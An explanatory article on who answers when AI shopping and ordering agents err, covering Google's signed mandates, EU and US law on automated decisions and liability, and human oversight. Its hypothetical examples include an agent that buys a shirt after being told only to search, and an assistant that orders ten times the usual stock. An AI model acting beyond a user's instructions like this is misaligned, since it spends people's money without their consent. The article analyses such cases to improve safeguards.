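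Google calls the signed documents *mandates*. In the version it announced, an *intent mandate* recorded what the buyer wanted, a *cart mandate* recorded the exact items and price, and a *payment mandate* told the card network and the bank that an agent was involved. If the buyer was present, a purchase went like this:

1. The owner asks the assistant for candles, and the assistant records the request as an intent mandate.
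2. The assistant finds a seller, whose software puts together a cart, for example 4 boxes at $12 each. The seller signs the cart to confirm that it will honour those terms.
3. The owner sees the final cart and signs it. Nobody can then change the quantity or price without invalidating the signature.
4. The payment goes through with a payment mandate, which shows that the buyer was present.

If the buyer was absent, the signature came at the beginning:

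1. The owner signs an intent mandate that sets conditions, such as the product, a maximum price and a period.
2. The assistant waits until the conditions are met, then produces the cart mandate on the owner's behalf. A seller who isn't sure what the owner wants can ask the owner to come back and confirm.
3. The payment mandate shows that the buyer was absent, which the bank can take into account when it decides whether the payment looks suspicious.

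In both cases, the seller, the bank and the maker of the assistant can later check a set of linked records. These show that a buyer who was present approved these 4 boxes at this price, but that an absent buyer approved only the conditions. An absent buyer is in effect setting a standing rule, so whether the assistant buys what they want depends on how well the rule describes it.

### Why the record may not settle a dispute

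A good record of a purchase doesn't necessarily show that the user wanted it. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Fortune, August 2026), by the researcher Aashis Luitel, makes this criticism with an invented example. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The retailer can show that the order came through the user's account, the agent's maker can show the instruction, and the payment service can show the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the instruction.

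Part of the problem is that permission to use an account usually lasts longer than a task. The user may have connected the agent to the retailer weeks earlier, and the retailer's website still accepts that connection. The website cannot detect that today's instruction was only to search.

Luitel lists five things that would have to be in place for such records to hold anyone to account:

- a verifiable link between the user's account, the particular agent and the task
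- limits that apply to that task
- a link between all the records of the transaction
- a check before each action
- records that reveal any later changes

The agent's maker would turn a user's request to find a shirt into limits that other companies' systems can enforce, such as searching for at most 15 minutes and buying nothing. The user would approve these limits before the agent starts. Payment systems have begun to combine these steps, according to Luitel, and Google's protocol can show what information each party to a disputed transaction had.

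The protocol should help most in a case like the shirt purchase, if the retailer requires a signed mandate. The user never signed a cart or a permission to buy, so the retailer could refuse the order, and the missing signature would support the user in a dispute. The protocol helps much less if the retailer accepts an ordinary login and a stored card, because the agent can then buy the shirt without a mandate.

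A user's signature also helps less if the conditions they signed were badly worded. It proves that the user approved the text, but not that they read it carefully or that it matched what they had asked for. People can make mistakes when approving a list of limits for the same reasons they do with any other approval request.

The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, covers part of this. The bill would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records and would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to identify or develop standards for proving that a user authorized an agent. Luitel objects that the bill would not expressly require evidence that connects the systems of all the companies involved.

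### A monthly candle order, from instruction to dispute

Suppose the owner tells the assistant, "Keep candles in stock." The assistant again misreads the sales records and plans to order 40 boxes a month instead of 4.

Whether the owner has to approve the order depends on the product. If it goes through ChatGPT Wallet, the owner has to approve it every month and can notice the quantity each time. If a Grok Bot routine emails the order from the Bot's own address, the email stays in the drafts until the owner presses "Send". If the routine orders on a website with a saved card, it may pay without asking. Mistral's Work asks before it sends the order, unless the owner has already allowed its email function.

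Now suppose the shop and the candle maker use a payment system built on Google's protocol, and the owner wants the order to run without monthly approval. The assistant turns the instruction into conditions for the owner to sign: candles from this supplier, once a month, at no more than $15 a box, until cancelled. The conditions look sensible, and the owner signs them without noticing that they don't limit the quantity.

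On the first of the month, the assistant requests 40 boxes at $12 each. The supplier and price match the conditions, so the candle maker's software signs the cart, and $480 leaves the shop's account. The owner is travelling and misses the notice. By the time the owner gets back and finds the stockroom full, a second order has gone out, bringing the total to $960.

The owner disputes both charges. Everyone's records are in order:

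| Who holds the record | What it shows | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| The candle maker | Two carts of 40 boxes, within the signed conditions | That the shop sells only 4 boxes a month |
| The bank | Two valid payments, made while the owner was absent | Why the assistant chose 40 |
| The maker of the assistant | The instruction, the signed conditions and the misread sales figure | That the owner would have accepted 40 boxes |

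The records consistently show that the assistant made the mistake, but also that the candle maker had no reason to refuse the order, which is bad for the owner. The owner may have to settle for returning most of the boxes and paying a fee, or try to recover the money from the company that makes the assistant.

If the owner had also signed a limit of 6 boxes and $80 a month, which leaves room for the 10% price rise, the order for 40 would have failed before any money moved, provided the candle maker or the bank checked it against the limit. If they had let it through anyway, the same records would have shown that it broke the owner's conditions.

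Before arguing about the first two orders, the owner should cancel the signed permission and check that the candle maker has received the cancellation. A dispute can easily last longer than a month, and without the cancellation another 40 boxes will arrive in that time.

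## Who answers when people are barely involved

The records of the candle order can show what went wrong, but somebody still has to bear the loss. How data protection law and medical device rules apply depends partly on whether a person really made a decision, or could have. Contract, payment and liability law determine who pays once software has acted. Lawmakers wrote much of this law before AI agents existed, and courts have hardly begun to apply it to agents.

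### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An order for candles isn't a decision about a person, so Article 22 doesn't cover it. But if the shop were in the EU and its assistant rejected job applicants by itself, Article 22 would probably apply.

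An organisation may still make such a decision automatically if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person give their own view, contest the outcome and have a human intervene.

Adding an employee who clicks "approve" doesn't avoid these rules. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) notes that European data protection authorities require human involvement to be meaningful, and a reviewer who accepts every score doesn't meet that requirement. Their guidelines also require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision.

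The SCHUFA ruling extended Article 22 to companies that supply the advice. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked what it was based on, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details and said that its customers made the decisions. According to the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the German court that referred the case feared a gap in the law. SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score because it hadn't decided anything, and the lender couldn't because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

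The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed this gap by holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that this depended on the factual finding that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases. The same score might therefore be a decision when one lender uses it and only advice when another does, which is a problem for a supplier that can't see how its customers use its scores.

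A lender that refuses nearly everyone with a low score might still be able to show that its staff really decide, but it would need evidence of how they check the scores. The ruling didn't ban credit scores. A national law can authorise them, although the German court doubted that German law did.

In a second ruling, in February 2025, the CJEU held that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied to a person. They can't refuse by citing trade secrets, but must submit that claim to the authority or court. Three months later an Austrian court gave a credit agency four weeks to supply such an explanation, according to Rijo.

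Regulators can impose large penalties when no human reviews automated decisions. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* describes a case that began with complaints from 171 French drivers. The Dutch regulator found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software had suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the regulator's deputy chair said a human should have reviewed these decisions first.

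Uber has appealed, and says in a Reuters report carried by Euronext that the suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent removals. If the courts accept this, they will still have to decide whether a short suspension, during which a driver earns nothing through Uber, is significant enough for Article 22 to apply.

The article did not change in 2026, but it may in 2027. The European Commission had proposed rewriting it as part of a wider simplification of digital law. A draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). On 21 October, the Council announced an agreed position on the whole package in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The EU institutions will negotiate with each other next, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

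Britain has already loosened its version. Since 5 February 2026, organisations there may make significant automated decisions if they provide safeguards, except when those decisions use sensitive data such as health records. California's new rules on automated decisions, by contrast, add duties from 1 January 2027.

### Rules about whether a person could have stepped in

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include those that select job applicants or judge whether someone can repay a loan. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override or reverse an output, and stop the system. The Act also requires organisations that use such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training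 and authority.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A recruitment system first sold to private employers in November 2027 could therefore stay outside Article 14 as long as its design stays much the same.

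The same regulation relaxed the general duty to train staff, so organisations must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but no longer have to ensure it. That seems unfortunate, because the law relies on overseers knowing when to distrust a system. Mitchell and colleagues also object that frameworks like the AI Act list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether they realistically can.

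In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies a test of this kind to software that advises clinicians. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions under which such software is not regulated as a medical device. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work from medical information, and must support a health professional's judgement without replacing it. It must also be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

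To meet the last condition, the FDA recommends that the developer describe in plain language how the software works, what data it is based on and how well it performed in clinical studies. The software should also show what is missing or unusual in the patient's information, and put the most useful facts first. Software for urgent decisions doesn't meet the condition even if its explanations are good, because the clinician probably won't have time to read them. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems can meet it, but not if the prediction is for the next 24 hours.

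The FDA revised this guidance in January 2026. It now tolerates software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate. Previously, developers were safer offering a list. But according to National Law Review, the guidance has new wording under which the FDA also considers time pressure and the level of automation when it judges whether independent review is possible.

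The FDA's test concerns what the software is intended to let clinicians do, not what they actually do. The FDA says only that some developers may need to test whether users can follow the explanation. The physicians who accepted wrong answers about skin disease because the citations were convincing could review the basis for the advice, and did.

| Rule | What matters | Consequence if it's missing | Position in December 2026 |
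|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A person took a meaningful part in the decision | The decision is unlawful unless an exception applies | In force, with changes under negotiation |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The design lets people oversee and stop the system | The high-risk system doesn't comply | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| FDA guidance | A clinician can review the basis for the advice | The software counts as a medical device | Current version dates from 29 January 2026 |

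### Who pays when software gets it wrong

The shop owner would have to rely on the ordinary law of contracts, payments and compensation to recover the price of 36 unwanted boxes, because none of those rules would help.

A company is generally responsible for what its software tells customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that customers could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Another page on the website contradicted this. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's information, which the tribunal took to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for itself. The tribunal rejected this argument, found that the airline had been careless and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

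A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided this case, so other courts don't have to follow the ruling. The result is hardly surprising, though, since a company would also be responsible for a carelessly written leaflet. The chatbot only gave advice, and Moffatt decided to buy, but Moffatt had no good reason to check one page of the airline's website against another.

American law lets software form a valid contract, for example by placing an order, even if no person reviews what it did or the terms it agreed to. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, sets out this rule for what it calls "electronic agents". Its drafters had simple automatic ordering systems in mind, but they noted in the official commentary that artificial intelligence might one day let such programs act autonomously, and they left courts free to interpret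 the definition of "electronic agent" accordingly.

The federal E-SIGN Act also requires that the agent's action be legally attributable to the person it would bind. If the owner told the assistant to keep candles in stock and gave it an ordering tool, a court would very likely attribute the order to the shop. If the owner told it only to compare prices, attribution is much less certain, because the seller, like the retailer in the shirt example, can't see the instruction.

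The owner might also escape the contract if the candle maker knew, or had reason to know, that the order was a mistake. A candle maker who has sold the shop 4 boxes a month for years has some reason to question an order for 40. But if the candle maker's own software accepted the order, there may be no person who could have suspected a mistake.

Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a version of this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, one trader's program sold at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange cancelled the trades. The court considered what the programmer had known from writing the program until the trades took place. It found that the programmer had not known of any mistake, and held that the exchange had broken its contract. That approach works for a program that always does the same thing in the same circumstances, but it is harder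 to apply to a language model, whose makers often can't predict what it will do.

US rules for consumer bank accounts protect people better against thieves than against those they allow to make payments for them. A transfer is unauthorised if somebody other than the consumer made it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. But if the consumer gave another person a card and permission to use it, and that person exceeds that permission, the consumer is fully liable until they tell the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. The official explanation gives relatives and co-workers as examples. If courts or regulators treat an AI agent the same way, someone who lets an agent use their card will be liable for payments that go beyond what they allowed.

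These rules don't cover the shop's business bank account. The shop has more protection with a credit card, since the $50 limit on liability for unauthorised use generally extends to business cards. However, a use isn't unauthorised if the card's user appeared to have permission, and saving a card in the assistant's settings may well create that appearance.

Since 1 January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it or that others share the fault. The law creates no new right to compensation, so an injured person still has to prove an ordinary claim such as negligence.

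The EU's new product liability directive goes further for some kinds of harm. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. An injured person has to show only that the product was defective and caused the damage, not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses or if the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

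But the shop would get nothing for its candles, because only individuals can claim. The directive covers injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. Someone could claim if an agent permanently deleted their family photographs, but a business could not claim if an agent bought it too much stock. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, so each country's own law still governs claims based on a company's carelessness.

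| Question | Fairly settled | Untested for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Does a company answer for its software's statements? | Yes, as it would for its other statements | How far people may rely on a chatbot that carries warnings |
| Can software make a contract with nobody watching? | Yes, in the US | Whether an order against instructions binds the user |
| Must a consumer pay for a stranger's transfer? | Mostly not, if they report it quickly | Whether an agent that goes too far is like a stranger or like a trusted relative |
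| Is "the AI did it" a defence? | Not in California | How much an AI's unpredictability helps a defendant argue that harm was unforeseeable |
| Is software a product? | Yes, under the new EU directive | What safety people are entitled to expect from an agent |

### The operator of Uber's test car

Legal responsibility and blame don't always fall on the same party. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how a person who works with an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system and the company behind it. Elish calls this person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

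People often apply the idea to a death in Tempe, Arizona. On the night of 18 March 2018 a test car driven by Uber's software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel and was supposed to take over if the software failed.

The National Transportation Safety Board found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash. But it kept changing its classification of her, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it never correctly predicted her path. Uber hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians outside crossings. When the software detected an emergency, Uber had programmed it to wait a second before braking, to avoid reacting to false alarms. Uber had also disabled the car maker's own emergency braking while its software was driving.

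Vasquez was looking down at a phone for much of the trip and looked up about a second before the crash. The investigators named this inattention as the probable cause and said an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid or soften the collision. They also blamed Uber for assessing risk poorly, supervising its operators badly and doing too little about the complacency that automation brings. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one some months before the crash, and it rarely checked its recordings of operators.

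Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death, and in 2019 a prosecutor decided that there was no basis for criminal charges against the company. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and got three years of supervised probation.

The case supports Elish's argument only in part. Vasquez had a brake, a steering wheel and enough time, and chose to look at a phone, so the operator did have some control. But Uber had designed a job of watching a car drive itself for hours, removed the colleague who might have noticed the phone, and switched off the backup. Uber could have made any of those decisions differently without requiring a person to stay alert all night. Vasquez had the least influence over them but received the only criminal conviction.

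A person who reviews an agent's requests can have much less control than Vasquez, who could see the road. A reviewer shown only "Allow the assistant to use 'place_order'?" can approve or refuse, but can't see what the agent would order or why.

### Does it help to require an overseer?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) uses this worry to argue against policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green examined 41 of these policies. Some ban decisions made solely by a computer, some stress that officials may depart from the algorithm's advice, and some require human involvement to be meaningful.

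Green's first main objection is that people can't do what the policies expect of them, because they don't reliably recognise bad advice and often override good advice. The second is that the policies make it easier to adopt flawed algorithms. An agency that might otherwise have to prove that its software works can promise that an official will make the final decision. When the software fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the official.

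Green would require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all and that any human oversight the agency relies on has worked when tested. The public could then review that evidence, and the agency would need approval to go ahead.

The first objection fits the poor results of Anthropic's testers, but people did much better in Yan's study. The difference is a better reason to test oversight, roughly as Green proposes, than to give up on it. The second objection depends on what a required overseer replaces. Adding an overseer to spending caps and good testing does no obvious harm, but having one makes things worse if it is the reason nobody set a cap.

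Defenders of oversight rules can reply that a named person is useful even if they catch few errors. Someone harmed by a decision needs to be able to complain to a person who can correct it. A company whose managers must sign off on a system also has a reason to check whether it works.

Accountability mostly doesn't require a person who approves each action. Moffatt got compensation from Air Canada without anyone finding out which employee was in charge of the chatbot. The compensation depended on the airline being identifiable, solvent and unable to pass responsibility to the software.

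Holding a company liable can also give it a stronger reason to be careful than naming a reviewer does. Suppose 1,000 shops each lose $100 a year because an AI assistant misreads sales records, and its maker could fix the fault for $20,000. If the maker has to pay the $100,000 in losses, it will save money by fixing the fault. If its terms of service leave the losses with the shops, each shop has lost too little to justify a lawsuit and can't repair the software itself.

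A named person helps most when a decision needs to be reversed quickly. A driver whose account is suspended needs someone who can reopen it, not a payment two years later. The named person must have real authority. The head of collections in Michigan's unemployment agency lacked it when wrongly accused people were losing their tax refunds.

A rule that holds someone responsible for a system should name a person who can change it or switch it off and has the budget to repair it. British banking has worked this way since 2016. Each senior manager at a bank has a written statement of responsibilities, and the regulator can act against managers personally if they fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. An employee who clicks "approve" 200 times a shift shouldn't carry that liability. Mitchell and colleagues find that responsibility for overseeing agents now falls almost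 entirely on users, although developers and employers decide most of what those users can see.

### The candle order under three arrangements

Suppose again that the assistant misreads the shop's records and arrives at 40 boxes instead of 4. In the first arrangement it recommends 40, and the owner types the order into the supplier's website. In the second it asks for approval, and the owner clicks without reading. In the third it has permission to order by itself.

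The candle maker can probably demand payment in all three cases, unless it had reason to suspect a mistake. The arrangements differ in how much of the loss the owner should be able to pass on to the company that makes the assistant. Nobody has settled this for agents, but it's reasonable to ask who had the information to spot the error, who could have prevented it and who benefited from the arrangement:

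| | Advice followed | Request approved unread | No request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | The owner saw the number and had the till records | The owner, if the request showed the quantity; otherwise nobody | Nobody looked at this order, but the maker knew best how often the assistant misreads records |
| Control | The owner chose and typed the quantity | The owner could refuse, but the maker designed the request | The owner gave permission and set any limits, and the maker decided which limits to offer |
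| Benefit | The owner saved a calculation | The owner saved most of the work | The owner saved nearly all of it, and the maker could sell a more useful product |

When the owner follows the assistant's advice, the owner bears most of the responsibility. The maker bears more of it if it advertised the recommendations as safe to follow without checking, or if the assistant handled all the sales records and the owner had no independent information to check the advice against.

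Responsibility for the unread request depends largely on what the screen showed. If it showed "You usually order 4", the owner had the decisive fact and ignored it. If it showed only the tool's name and a plausible reason, reading it carefully would not have prevented the loss, so the maker should bear most of it. A maker that sends 200 requests a day has a weak defense even with a good screen, because it could have predicted that people would stop reading.

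Even when the owner didn't request a particular order, they were involved, because their decision to let the assistant order covered every later order. If the maker offered a limit of 6 boxes and the owner turned it off, the owner took the risk knowingly. If the maker gave the assistant unlimited ordering by default, or offered no limit on quantity, it withheld the most effective precaution from the owner and should answer for much of the result.

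The outcome changes again if the owner pays a student to approve the assistant's requests on Saturdays, and the student can't open the till records and doesn't know how many candles the shop sells. An employer generally answers to outsiders for what employees do at work, so the shop still owes the candle maker its money. But the owner may well blame the student, who had the least information, almost no control and no share in the savings. That would make the student a moral crumple zone. The owner could avoid this by giving the student access to the till records and permission to leave any order until Monday.

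The law may not divide the loss this way. The maker's terms of service probably limit what a business customer can recover, whatever the screen showed. An owner should therefore read those terms before giving an assistant more freedom, and set the assistant's limits on the assumption that the shop will bear any loss the terms exclude.

### Records that show who could have prevented it

A log of the assistant's actions shows that it ordered 40 boxes. To show who was responsible, the owner also needs evidence about the people and companies around it:

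- *The screen as the person saw it.* A later reconstruction might include a quantity that the original request left out.
- *What the person did with it.* This means how long they took, whether they opened the sales figures and how many other requests they had handled that day.
- *The person's authority.* A note of who could refuse or delay an order, and whether anyone had ever done so, helps to distinguish a reviewer from a scapegoat.
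- *The history of the settings.* It should show who gave each permission and when, which limits the product offered and what the defaults were.
- *The data the assistant read.* The owner should keep the sales record as it stood at the time, since someone may correct it the next day.
- *What the maker knew.* Earlier complaints about misread records, test results and warnings to customers all bear on whether the error was foreseeable.
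- *What the supplier knew.* The shop's past orders show whether 40 boxes should have looked strange.
- *Attempts to stop it.* The times at which the owner cancelled and each company received the cancellation decide who pays for the second delivery.

The owner can keep most of these records, but not the maker's records of complaints and test results. A larger customer can ask for access to those in its contract, but a small shop probably can't, and might see them only if it sues. Somebody also has to be able to match the different companies' records of the same order. Fortune points out that a retailer may recognise the company that supplies an agent without knowing which agent placed the order, and that a payment service may identify the same customer differently. If the assistant attached an order number to every message, payment and log entry, that would solve much of this with little effort.

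The records must also last long enough. The AI Act, as adopted, will require users of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs for at least six months, but in most US states a buyer or seller has four years to sue over a sale of goods. The shop can delete routine entries after a few months and keep the file on any disputed order longer.
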